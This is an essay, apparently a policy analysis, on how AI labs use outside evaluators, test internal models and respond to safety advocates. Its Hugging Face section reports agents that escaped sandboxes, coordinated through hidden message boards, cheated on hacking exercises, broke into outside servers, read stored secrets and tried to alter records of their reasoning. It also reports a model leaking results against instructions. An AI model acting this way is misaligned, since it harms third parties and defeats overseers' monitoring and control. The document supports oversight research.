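On September 18, 2026, Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, six days after Anthropic's chief executive promised to bring in outside evaluators. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which includes red-teaming models and testing their safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) promises evaluators access "comparable to an employee's". They will be able to observe a model during training, follow decisions about how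 to build and deploy it, and talk directly to staff. They may also check whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments, which an evaluator who sees only a finished model cannot do.

Anthropic acknowledged that many details of its deal with Accenture for in-house safety evaluation were undecided. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for now but thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Anthropic said it would also bring in other evaluators and that Accenture would work with other developers, as ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reported. It was also discussing a role for METR, which would use its own funds.

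OpenAI signed its agreements two months later, and their terms are narrower and more detailed. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, gives the fullest account in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December, reviewing the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar faults. They will have access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and to the models' raw reasoning and many records of earlier tests.

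Transluce may ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Each Transluce employee who takes part also needs OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI may ask for cuts to the report to protect non-public information. Transluce cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. But it will tell the public what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. The complete findings will go to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee.

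| Evaluator | Lab | Task | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture | Anthropic | Red-team models, assess alignment and test safeguards | Sells Anthropic's products to other businesses |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Find out whether models could secretly work against the company | May talk freely only to staff OpenAI has approved |
| METR | OpenAI | Look for misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run | Covers less than METR had proposed |
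| Transluce | OpenAI | Judge the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with no publication on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Analyse what happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo has a team of six for four months, the most substantial of the OpenAI arrangements whose length is public. Its weak point is the limits on conversations with staff. NPR reported that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved approaches the team, the evaluators must tell the company before any substantial discussion. They also cannot publish what an employee told them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can verify it themselves. Under these rules, an employee who thought managers were ignoring a danger would probably hesitate to mention it, especially after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October.

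One of the three, Mikita Balesni, said he had watched outside evaluators haggle with OpenAI over small improvements in access during his last week. He asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer. thezvi welcomed the four projects but pointed out that none checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Transluce says its access does not compare with an employee's.

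OpenAI says it has to balance access against security and confidentiality, and that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, wrote that the company was giving them deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. That seems true, if incomplete, since a year earlier outsiders would have had little chance of examining OpenAI's training data and monitoring systems on site. Anthropic has promised much more than OpenAI but said less about the terms, so it is too early to say which lab's evaluators will learn more.

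### How independent are the evaluators?

On the same day that Anthropic announced its partnership, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations published an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They wanted every frontier lab to bring in evaluators under at least five conditions:

- Evaluators should be meaningfully independent and have full control over what they write.
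- Labs should use several organisations with different expertise, and let them disagree in public.
- Evaluators should be free to publish their findings and to speak to the company's board, subject only to temporary cuts for reasons such as security and privacy.
- Labs should not be able to punish evaluators for unflattering conclusions, whether through lawsuits or by ending their funding.
- Access should match that of the lab's own highly privileged employees.

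The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, but also Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, and Arvind Narayanan, who thinks of AI as a normal technology. Evidently, people can support inspection even if they disagree about the risk of extinction. Several signatories run evaluation organisations, which stand to gain from the demand.

Neither lab clearly meets all the conditions. Transluce can take a complaint straight to a board committee, as the letter recommends, but it has far less access than an employee, and OpenAI can ask for cuts on wider grounds than the letter allows. Accenture has been promised better access, but its other business with Anthropic is a problem under the first condition, that evaluators "should not have other significant commercial business" with the labs they examine. In December 2025 Anthropic (2025) had announced a joint business group with Accenture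 and training on Claude for about 30,000 Accenture staff. When NPR asked about the conflict of interest, Anthropic did not respond and Accenture referred to the press releases, which did not mention the conflict.

The auditor Arthur Andersen had a similar conflict at Enron, the energy company that collapsed in the early 2000s. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) recall in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the company whose accounts it was supposed to check, and ignored signs of fraud. Accenture, however, is too big to depend on the evaluation contract. It puts its yearly revenue at about $70 billion, and the $1 billion it plans to invest over five years is about 0.3% of that per year. But the wider Claude business may be worth a good deal more to it, and a harsh report could put that business at risk.

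METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it said in one of its reports that working with unreleased models, and using AI products without paying for all the computing power, encourages it to keep "a cordial relationship with AI companies". Critics including David Sacks, a former AI adviser at the White House, have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replied that it accepts no funding from AI companies or their executives, which addresses the concern about money but not the one about personal ties.

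Joe Bak-Coleman has pressed that complaint furthest. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), he traced the connections between the labs, the philanthropists who fund AI safety and the members of the AI Evaluator Forum. He found that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities, that those charities set up evaluators, and that staff move freely among all of them. He asked how people would react if BP and Shell's backers paid for the body that inspected the two companies. He then applied METR's own test for conflicts of interest, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the assessment materially less.

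His second article, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), examines AEF-1 itself. The checklist question on employment is about whether evaluators currently work for the lab or its direct competitors, so someone who left the lab last month, or has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. The journal PNAS, by comparison, counts any competing interest from the previous 48 months.

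Bak-Coleman gave examples of ties between evaluators and AI companies. One person who worked on METR's assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job there at the time. A researcher who had left OpenAI for METR was credited in a METR report on OpenAI, and the checklist did not mention the earlier job. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire now works inside OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. AEF-1 requires an evaluator to disclose such a stake if the investor still holds it, but does not forbid the work.

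These are real gaps, and copying a medical journal's rules would easily close most of them. METR apparently disclosed the job talks on its own page about the assessment, even though the checklist did not require it. Bak-Coleman says his argument is about the structure, not anyone's intentions, so it does not show that these ties changed any finding. Apollo's advice on Opus 4 is some evidence that an evaluator who needs a lab's cooperation can still be harsh. But Koivula and Tlaie cite research on financial auditing in which similar incentives systematically biased auditors' findings in management's favour. Such a bias would show up in close calls, where an outsider is unlikely to notice it.

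A ban on all such ties would exclude many of the best-qualified people, as Anthropic's rule for outside reviewers probably does. Longer disclosure periods and a delay before an evaluator can join a lab would exclude far fewer of them. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods among its rules for the new evaluators.

Pooled funding would make evaluators less dependent on any one lab for money. Koivula and Tlaie take the German TÜV as their example. It began after a boiler explosion in 1865, when more than 20 entrepreneurs founded a joint association to inspect and insure boilers. An inspector paid by many companies can risk offending one of them. But evaluators also need access to models, and under the current arrangements only the lab they are testing can give it, so METR would need Anthropic's permission to see its next model even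 if METR refused every donation.

### Testing a model and having a say

Outside evaluators' findings inform the lab's decision about whether to release a model. Patricia Paskov, of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, described a cycle of testing and fixing that continues until the developer makes that decision. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says outside assessments can help its member companies by confirming safety claims, adding an independent method and supplying missing expertise.

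Late testing weakens the evaluators' influence further. SecureBio had four business days with Astra shortly before launch, when a bad result would have been hard to act on. Publishing gives evaluators some leverage, because a lab that launches a model despite a severe warning has to explain itself, as Anthropic did with Opus 4. They lose this leverage if the lab can delay the report until after release or if the contract forbids publication.

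Transluce can raise concerns directly with OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which could in principle stop a release. But its pilot agreement covers disagreements over access, cuts and other working conditions, and gives it no role in approving models. OpenAI and Transluce plan to follow the pilot with a longer assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027. thezvi quotes OpenAI's plan to share information at that stage on how test results inform its release decisions.

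## Is anyone outside consulted before a lab uses a model itself?

Labs usually don't consult anyone outside before using a model themselves, and none of the three leading labs has a general rule that requires it. OpenAI's own staff review a model before it moves from research to internal use. Apollo's warning about an early version of Claude Opus 4 was unusual because it covered use inside Anthropic as well as release.

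Outsiders see some internal models. For a report on AI agents that might deliberately cause harm inside a company, METR tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and read the models' reasoning. The labs could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but had no editorial control. There is no sign, though, that any lab made its internal use of a model depend on the result.

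METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argued that checks before release come too late for some risks. Before release, staff can misuse a model, the model can act against its makers' wishes, and thieves can steal it. Withholding a model from customers, as with GPT-6.1 Astra, also doesn't settle whether staff may use it.

### Models that help to build their successors

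As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its internal software, up from under 10% before early 2025, according to a summary by Fudan University. A typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic acknowledges in *When AI builds itself* that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since lines of code measure quantity and are a poor measure of quality. Transformer reported in July that OpenAI had disclosed a hundredfold increase, over six months, in the share of its computing power used to write internal AI code.

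A model that writes research code can affect the next model through small changes, such as altering a few numbers in an experiment or leaving out an inconvenient result. Research is uncertain enough that staff might not notice. Labs also use their models to write security-critical code and analyse the results of safety tests, so a fault in one model could weaken the checks on its successor.

METR studied the effect of AI on Anthropic's research from August 12 to October 29, 2026. It concluded that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, also with great uncertainty. Employees estimated in informal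 polls that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive, which METR considered very weak evidence.

Customers did not have access to the models behind much of this progress. METR's November 5 report listed three recent models that Anthropic had not released. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the company had finished training them in July, August to September, and September to October, so the oldest had been ready for at least three months.

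The gap also affects what outsiders can infer from the models on sale. Anthropic had put the acceleration at 1.7 times in its Haiku 5.5 system card, and METR got 1.9 by adding newer, unreleased models. The difference is small compared with METR's confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could have argued that progress had not sped up at all, apart from a jump with Mythos.

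Anthropic gave METR a great deal of data and then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made the work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and might provide "a roadmap for others to go faster", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). This is a reasonable concern for a company that thinks AI is moving too fast, but the redactions mean readers have to trust METR's judgment.

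METR also compared Anthropic's public Risk Report from August with the private version and other internal data. It found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's Ajeya Cotra thought Anthropic had already crossed its policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration, beyond which an outside review can become mandatory. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would analyze where it stands against that policy.

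### The break-in at Hugging Face

The model behind most of the July 2026 incident was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so no check tied to a release would have covered it. OpenAI calls the model Internal Model 1 in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

OpenAI was testing the model on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises, in sandboxes that were supposed to have no internet access. Agents working on separate exercises found a way to leave messages for one another, got onto the internet and searched for answers on other companies' systems. Of the exercises they discussed in these messages, 93% were among the 198 that OpenAI's models had never solved. Most of the agents already had the right answer by cheating, but carried on because they wrongly believed that the marking program also checked how they had found it.

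The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI. A few agents refused to take part, and one called the others' behaviour "clearly unethical".

OpenAI's account shows who knew what, and when:

- **Late May:** An internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. The board's existence and significance were not apparent to the people who later led the security response.
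- **July 4 to 8:** The agents' activity crashed a software service that they all shared. Security staff rebuilt it, which happened to wipe the message board. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests, and the agents soon had a new board and internet access again.
- **July 16:** Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems.
- **July 19 and 20:** An alert led OpenAI's staff to the agents, and a day later they made the connection with Hugging Face.
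- **July 21:** OpenAI, which had by then contacted Hugging Face, told the public.

About eight weeks passed between the first sighting of unauthorised internet access and the public announcement. After the incident, OpenAI briefed its board's Safety and Security Committee on its new controls, hired the security company CrowdStrike to advise it, and invited METR and Redwood Research to investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) wrote in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that, except where they noted it, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions. But OpenAI had set the dates of the incident as July 7 to 13, which excluded the warning signs in May. About 1,200 agents used the message board during that week, according to Greenblatt.

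Asking outsiders beforehand might not have prevented the break-in. OpenAI's own staff had seen the behaviour, and two employees had warned executives about poor monitoring, so the company mainly failed to act on what it knew. Still, the software that monitors models' written reasoning did not cover these tests, and an outside reviewer might have asked whether it did. OpenAI later concluded that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

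OpenAI deactivated and encrypted Internal Model 1. It also paused some training and began to require monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or in tests. It isolated its sandboxes more strictly and expanded training that rewards models for stopping when a task is impossible. It promised clearer rules about which teams must respond to a warning and who can stop a run. Less than four weeks later, on September 20, staff were again unsure whether to stop an agent that had found a way onto the internet.

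In a smaller incident, a model that OpenAI's staff were already using posted some benchmark results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, after OpenAI had told it to keep them private. OpenAI reported that the model spent about an hour looking for a way out of its sandbox, whereas earlier models had given up. The company withdrew the model from staff until it had improved the safeguards, although no law required it to. Transformer estimates that OpenAI told the public at least ten weeks after the incident.

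### Safeguards missing inside the labs

Alan Chan and Sam Manning, researchers at GovAI, think the labs are generally too lax with their internal models. Chan told reporters in Washington on September 29 that such models "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing" (Gioino 2026, *We can't trust them completely*). Chan said labs had run models with safeguards against hacking switched off and had done too little red-teaming. Chan called this "potentially a factor" in the recent incidents but did not name a case. Chan also suspected that the tests labs publish before a release do not reflect how they have used the model.

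Manning worried about the evidence investigators rely on, because agents in the Hugging Face incident had tried to alter the records of their own reasoning. An earlier LessWrong post, *AI companies' unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks*, raised a similar concern about monitoring after a review of what the labs had published.

Both labs admit that the safeguards were off. OpenAI wrote in its first disclosure that it had "intentionally not enabled" them because the test was meant to measure how good the models were at hacking. OpenAI (2026) added that it would strengthen monitoring during internal tests. Anthropic said that Claude was running without the monitoring and filters used on public versions when it broke into three companies during tests.

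The labs have a good reason to remove some safeguards, since refusals hide what a model can do. But monitors can watch a model without changing its answers, so this reason does not justify switching them off. OpenAI seems to accept this, since its new monitoring rule covers tests. METR has red-teamed the systems that OpenAI and Anthropic use to monitor their internal agents, so outsiders have also had some chance to check them.

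### A wait before internal use

On November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it to develop later ones, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. The wait restricts only research aimed at improving future models, and CNA's account mentions no role for outside testers. Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January and delayed the full internal deployment of another. Amodei said the extra time had helped staff find and fix more than 18,000 security issues.

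Fourteen days is too short for a thorough outside assessment. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen notes that both the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and AEF-1 suggest at least 20 business days for many assessments. Testers who received a model the day its training ended would have ten business days before Anthropic could use it for research.

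Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, The Straits Times reported. If a lab finished a better model every 45 days, a 14-day wait would let its researchers use the newest model for the other 31 days. With a 60-day wait, they would always be at least one model behind.

Labs resist a long wait before using a new model themselves because, as 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) points out, none of them wants to slow down first. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself, CEO says* linked Anthropic's choice of a shorter period to pressure from investors. Amodei replied that even a limited delay stops a new model from starting work on its successor at once, and that Anthropic may lengthen the delay.

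Outsiders cannot easily check a waiting period if only the lab knows when training ended. A stronger version of the rule would have the lab register each new model with an auditor, who would confirm that the tests had finished before staff used the model. *Coordinated Pausing*, an older proposal, would have a developer pause some research when its model fails outside tests, and other developers pause related work. In one version, a single auditor tests the models of several developers who have agreed to pause.

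*Response to Coordinated Pausing* objects that labs could choose among several auditors, so an auditor who demanded a pause might lose clients to a more lenient competitor. The auditor might also face legal challenges from the lab it audited. A public body could avoid the first problem, since labs could not switch to another auditor.

Registration would also make testing many versions of a model burdensome, though a fault may appear in an early checkpoint. If each registered version meant another wait and another round of tests, a lab might register only the last version, or call a new model a minor update. The rule could instead apply to any large gain in capability, whatever the lab calls the version, but somebody would then have to measure the gain before the waiting period began.

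People also rush tests that are holding something up. *Attaching requirements to model releases* makes this complaint about checks before a launch, and adds that most of the risk probably comes from internal use anyway. A check before internal use would be better timed, but researchers waiting for a new tool could be as impatient as a sales team. A fixed wait has the advantage that nobody can shorten it by finishing the tests early.

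### Research only with released models

AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* proposes that when a model is nearly or fully able to automate AI research, its maker should release it to the public before using it for that research.

The argument is that models help to build their successors, so if a lab hands its research to a model with the wrong goals, those goals may carry over into later, more powerful models. By the time the lab tests one of these before release, it may be clever enough to look safe, and the company will be under pressure to sell it. Delaying only the release therefore does not address the danger of using the model inside the lab. It also gives governments and outside safety researchers less time to react, because they see the lab's models later.

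Anthropic, for example, began using the first version of Mythos internally on February 24, 2026, and about four months later had still not released it to the public. AI Futures Notes tentatively argues that Anthropic should have released it soon after training. Under the proposed rule, access for selected partners would not count as public release, so a lab in Anthropic's position would have to release the model to everyone or not use it in its own research.

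The most immediate objection to early release is misuse. Releasing Mythos early would have given attackers the same hacking tool as defenders. AI Futures Notes describes the risk of catastrophe from models at that level as quite low, but acknowledges that delaying more dangerous models would probably reduce misuse in the short term.

Release also helps other companies do AI research, which AI Futures Notes considers plausibly the biggest drawback. Rivals could use the model directly or train their own models on its answers. Labs can try to block such uses, as Anthropic has begun to do, but competitors would have a strong incentive to get around the blocks. Another objection is that staff learn how a model behaves by using it. AI Futures Notes would prefer that they learn this in settings with lower stakes than AI research.

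The proposal could also give a lab a reason to release a model sooner. If researchers could not use a model until customers had it, those who most wanted it for research would join those pressing for an early release, and outside testers might get even less time than SecureBio had with Astra. A minimum testing period before release would reduce that risk, but it would cause the delay that AI Futures Notes objects to. AI Futures Notes objects less to delay when the lab also slows development and internal use. In November, Anthropic put off training its next model and also paused the general release of new frontier models.

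## Do labs change course when outside advocates criticise them?

Labs have often done part of what safety advocates asked, usually late and in a weaker form. Advocates cannot test a model or attend the meeting where a company decides on a release. They rely on open letters, scorecards, campaigns and lobbying, all of which a company can ignore. When a company gives way, it is usually under some other pressure too, such as an accident, a state prosecutor or a competitor.

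### A pause nobody took and a policy many adopted

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. If the labs refused, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Thousands of people signed, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. No frontier lab announced a pause, and Musk launched the AI company xAI a few months later. Sam Altman replied in April that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. He also said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 at the time, which was roughly what the signatories wanted, although the company was not doing this in response to the letter.

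Anthropic did not pause either. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that pausing "made little sense back then" because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. In Amodei's view, the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying them to solve alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

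That argument is reasonable for alignment research, but a pause could have served other purposes. Governments could have started writing rules for testing, and labs could have worked on the monitoring that OpenAI lacked in July 2026, though neither would have got very far in six months.

Two months after the letter, the Center for AI Safety persuaded Altman and Amodei to sign a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Dellinger (2026), in *The Accelerationists Are Trying to Stop Anthropic*, dismissed it as agreeable and "ultimately meaningless". The statement committed the signatories to nothing, which probably made it easier to sign.

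A narrower proposal than a general pause had more success. Researchers at ARC Evals, the evaluator that became METR, argued that a lab should announce in advance which dangerous abilities it would test for, and stop if a model acquired one before protections were ready. This is the idea behind scaling policies, which most labs now call safety frameworks. It avoids the labs' main objection to a pause, because no lab has to stop until its tests show a need to. Anthropic drew on ARC Evals' advice and published its policy in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

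The labs had other reasons to adopt such policies. The British government asked leading companies to publish their safety policies for its AI summit in November 2023, and 16 companies promised governments at the Seoul summit in May 2024 that they would write frameworks. A framework also let a company show legislators and customers that it was careful without having to slow down. Unlike a typical advocate, ARC Evals had already tested unreleased models for OpenAI and Anthropic, so its success is better evidence that labs listen to trusted advisers than that they listen to people who write open letters.

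Anthropic changed this concession in February 2026, when it removed its unconditional commitment to pause. Jared Kaplan told TIME that this was not a U-turn, according to Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026), a Brazilian account of the dispute. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the industry, said the company was dropping its "veneer of safety" and thought its policies had always paid too much attention to future catastrophes and too little to the everyday errors of chatbots.

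### Grades and gag clauses

The Future of Life Institute also grades AI companies in its AI Safety Index. Semafor's *AI firms unprepared for existential risk, major reports argue* (2025) reported that Anthropic got the highest grade in July 2025, a C+. The institute said that no company had "anything like a coherent, actionable plan" for controlling increasingly powerful systems. In the same month another nonprofit, SaferAI, also rated Anthropic highest, at 35 out of 100.

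Decisions that changed because of a grade are hard to find. In 2026 the institute concluded that the largest companies had weakened key safety commitments, so the grades evidently did not prevent this. A scorecard combines many demands without setting deadlines, and a company can advertise that it ranked first without mentioning that the top grade was a C+. Still, reporters and legislators can use a grade without reading hundreds of pages of frameworks, and a company that wants safety-minded recruits has some reason to care about its grade.

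The criticism of Google over Gemini 2.5 Pro was easier to act on because it concerned one missing safety report. Google had published the report months before the British lawmakers sent their letter, so the letter cannot have prompted it. Earlier complaints may have hurried the company, or it may just have finished the report late. The letter probably mattered mainly as a warning about Google's next model.

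Labs seem to have responded quickly to criticism of the agreements that kept former staff quiet. In May 2024 reporters revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to disparage the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. Altman apologised, and OpenAI released former staff from the promise within days. *What could be more topical on the EAF* summarises a critic's post accusing Anthropic of using similar concealed clauses and backing down only after the outcry about OpenAI. An Anthropic co-founder described the old agreements as ambiguous, and the critic called this a lie.

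Neither company lost much by dropping the clauses, and keeping them would have looked terrible. But the change matters a lot to advocates, who depend on former employees to learn what happens inside the labs.

### The fight over OpenAI's nonprofit

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later set up a company under the nonprofit's control. In December 2024 it proposed that the nonprofit keep shares in the company but give up control. Former employees, academics and campaign groups objected that investors would then decide what happened to AGI. In April 2025 the campaign Not For Private Gain published an open letter asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities and companies in those states, to stop the plan.

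In May 2025 OpenAI announced that its nonprofit would stay in control. It said it made this decision after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the two attorneys general. The company finished its restructuring that October, with the nonprofit holding about a quarter of the shares and the power to appoint the board.

This is the biggest concession in any of these cases, and OpenAI gave advocates part of the credit. But the advocates could only write to the attorneys general, who had the power to take OpenAI to court. Musk was also suing the company over its move away from its charitable purpose. In May 2026, thezvi's *AI #169* reported that a court had dismissed his case because he waited too long. Advocates seem to have had the most effect when they persuaded somebody with legal power over the lab. They did not get everything they wanted, and Not For Private Gain still doubts that the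 nonprofit's safety committee would use its power to halt a release.

### What changed in September 2026?

Amodei's essay came at the end of an eventful summer.

- **July 21:** OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face.
- **July 28:** The "Pacing the Frontier" petition had 1,134 signatures from AI company employees, 533 of them from Anthropic. Amodei was one of the signatories.
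- **August:** OpenAI slowed its training, and Anthropic stopped training some unreleased models.
- **September 9:** Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic. Public attention to AI risk surged in the following days, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*.
- **September 11:** Joe Benton, who had led a safety team at Anthropic, explained why he had left two weeks earlier. He said he wanted to work "from the outside" to keep the public informed, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Report Exposes Severe AI Misuse* (2026).
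- **September 12:** Amodei's essay was online, and Altman had endorsed it.

Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mostly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the Hugging Face break-in, from which he concluded that a similar but more capable group of agents could do catastrophic damage. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group might take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He wrote that it would be a mistake to treat the break-in as one company's failure, because Anthropic and others had had milder incidents of the same kind.

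He proposed three steps. Labs would first let outside evaluators work inside them with access like an employee's, as bank supervisors sometimes do. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law made this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, whatever its competitors did.

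Advocates had for years asked for outside inspection, a slower pace and an international agreement. Amodei's versions of the last two are milder. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and he thought an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger. He also wants any slowdown to preserve the American lead over China, and supports restrictions on exporting advanced chips there, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks superintelligence would kill everyone, no matter who built it. He told Exame that the United States and China should supervise the most advanced chips together.

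Other lab heads were supportive but brief. "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," Altman wrote in a post reproduced in Reece's *Pacing the frontier* (2026). He said this had been a main subject of discussion at OpenAI for weeks, and he promised evaluators the same access. Musk replied, "Dario is right." According to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, neither man had endorsed the full plan. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was also supportive, but that President Trump rejected a slowdown and the Chinese government's response was hostile.

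This matters for judging the offer because its second and third steps depend on governments. While the president is refusing, a company risks little by promising to slow down if everyone else does. The promise about evaluators was a bigger commitment, and Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture six days later.

### What moved them?

Amodei's explanation fits the dates fairly well. OpenAI had slowed its training in August, before the resignations, and Altman's remark about weeks of discussion is consistent with that. OpenAI's representatives also said they had talked to Anthropic and Google about pausing, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026).

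Employees probably had a large influence too. Amodei linked to the petition and took the phrase "pacing the frontier" from it, and almost half of its signatures by late July came from Anthropic. Then Coxon wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly", and that Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first", according to Fortune. Anthropic first defended itself. A spokesperson said it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and mentioned its scaling policy, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. Within days of the resignation, Amodei wrote that addressing the risks required "even more prudence".

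Coxon's resignation may have affected when Amodei published his essay more than what he wrote in it. A long essay with a three-part plan usually takes more than three days to write, and Anthropic had to be ready to let outsiders into its offices.

Critics preferred a commercial explanation. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares, and the American midterm elections were less than two months away. Experts told the Associated Press that the labs wanted public favour and a chance to set the terms of their own oversight. The Los Angeles Times also carried the story, as *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026). Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that talk of existential risk distracted from present dangers such as military AI that already helps to kill people. Anthropic replied that it had called for regulation for several years, and OpenAI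 said that it had recently paused training.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, published in Tech Policy Press, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives encourage a race to the bottom, but noted that Anthropic was winning the race and telling investors that its potential market was worth $30 trillion. Alberto thought that the two leading American labs were so far ahead that a slowdown need not end the West's lead. A slowdown that affected every lab equally would keep the current leader in front.

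The accusation that safety talk is a business strategy predates the share sales. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", meaning it wanted rules that would burden its competitors. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, thought that Anthropic's leaders were not faking their worries. Their record seems to support him, since several of them were worried about AI long before they had anything to sell. Sincere leaders can still time their warnings to suit the business, but warning that their own products may become uncontrollable is unlikely to reassure investors.

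The most likely explanation is that the break-in and the faster progress changed what the leaders believed, and their employees made it hard to keep quiet. Advocates had less direct influence. Amodei took up several of their proposals but made a point of rejecting the 2023 pause letter. Advocates also had a slower, indirect influence that nobody can measure. They and evaluators had spent years working out the proposals he later took up, and many of the employees who signed the petition had probably met these ideas through the safety community.

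### "Not a safe AI company"

Advocates soon stopped treating the September essay as a victory. That autumn the press obtained a draft federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had given to a few congressional offices. Critics objected mainly that it would override many state laws, including, they feared, laws that might let a state block a dangerous model. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the company would revise the bill's wording to make clear that states kept an important role, for instance in setting standards for independent evaluators. thezvi, who includes the reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thought Anthropic was making marginal changes without accepting the central problem.

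This is a clear case of a lab responding quickly to advocates on a specific text. The company had a reason to respond even if the advocates had not persuaded it, because it is hard to win support in Congress for a safety bill that safety groups oppose.

Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, then published a longer list of complaints, which thezvi reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. It included the weakened scaling policy, Anthropic's heavy spending on automating AI research, and a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that a misconfiguration had caused the incidents where Claude broke into outside systems. Anthropic later withdrew from that position. Amodei replied with a long list of his own, which included Anthropic's support for California's SB 53 (a law on safety transparency), the delay of Mythos, its dispute with the Defense Department, and strict filters on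 questions about biology. thezvi welcomed the reply and accepted that these choices had required sacrifices, but thought that other considerations had left Anthropic little choice in several of them.

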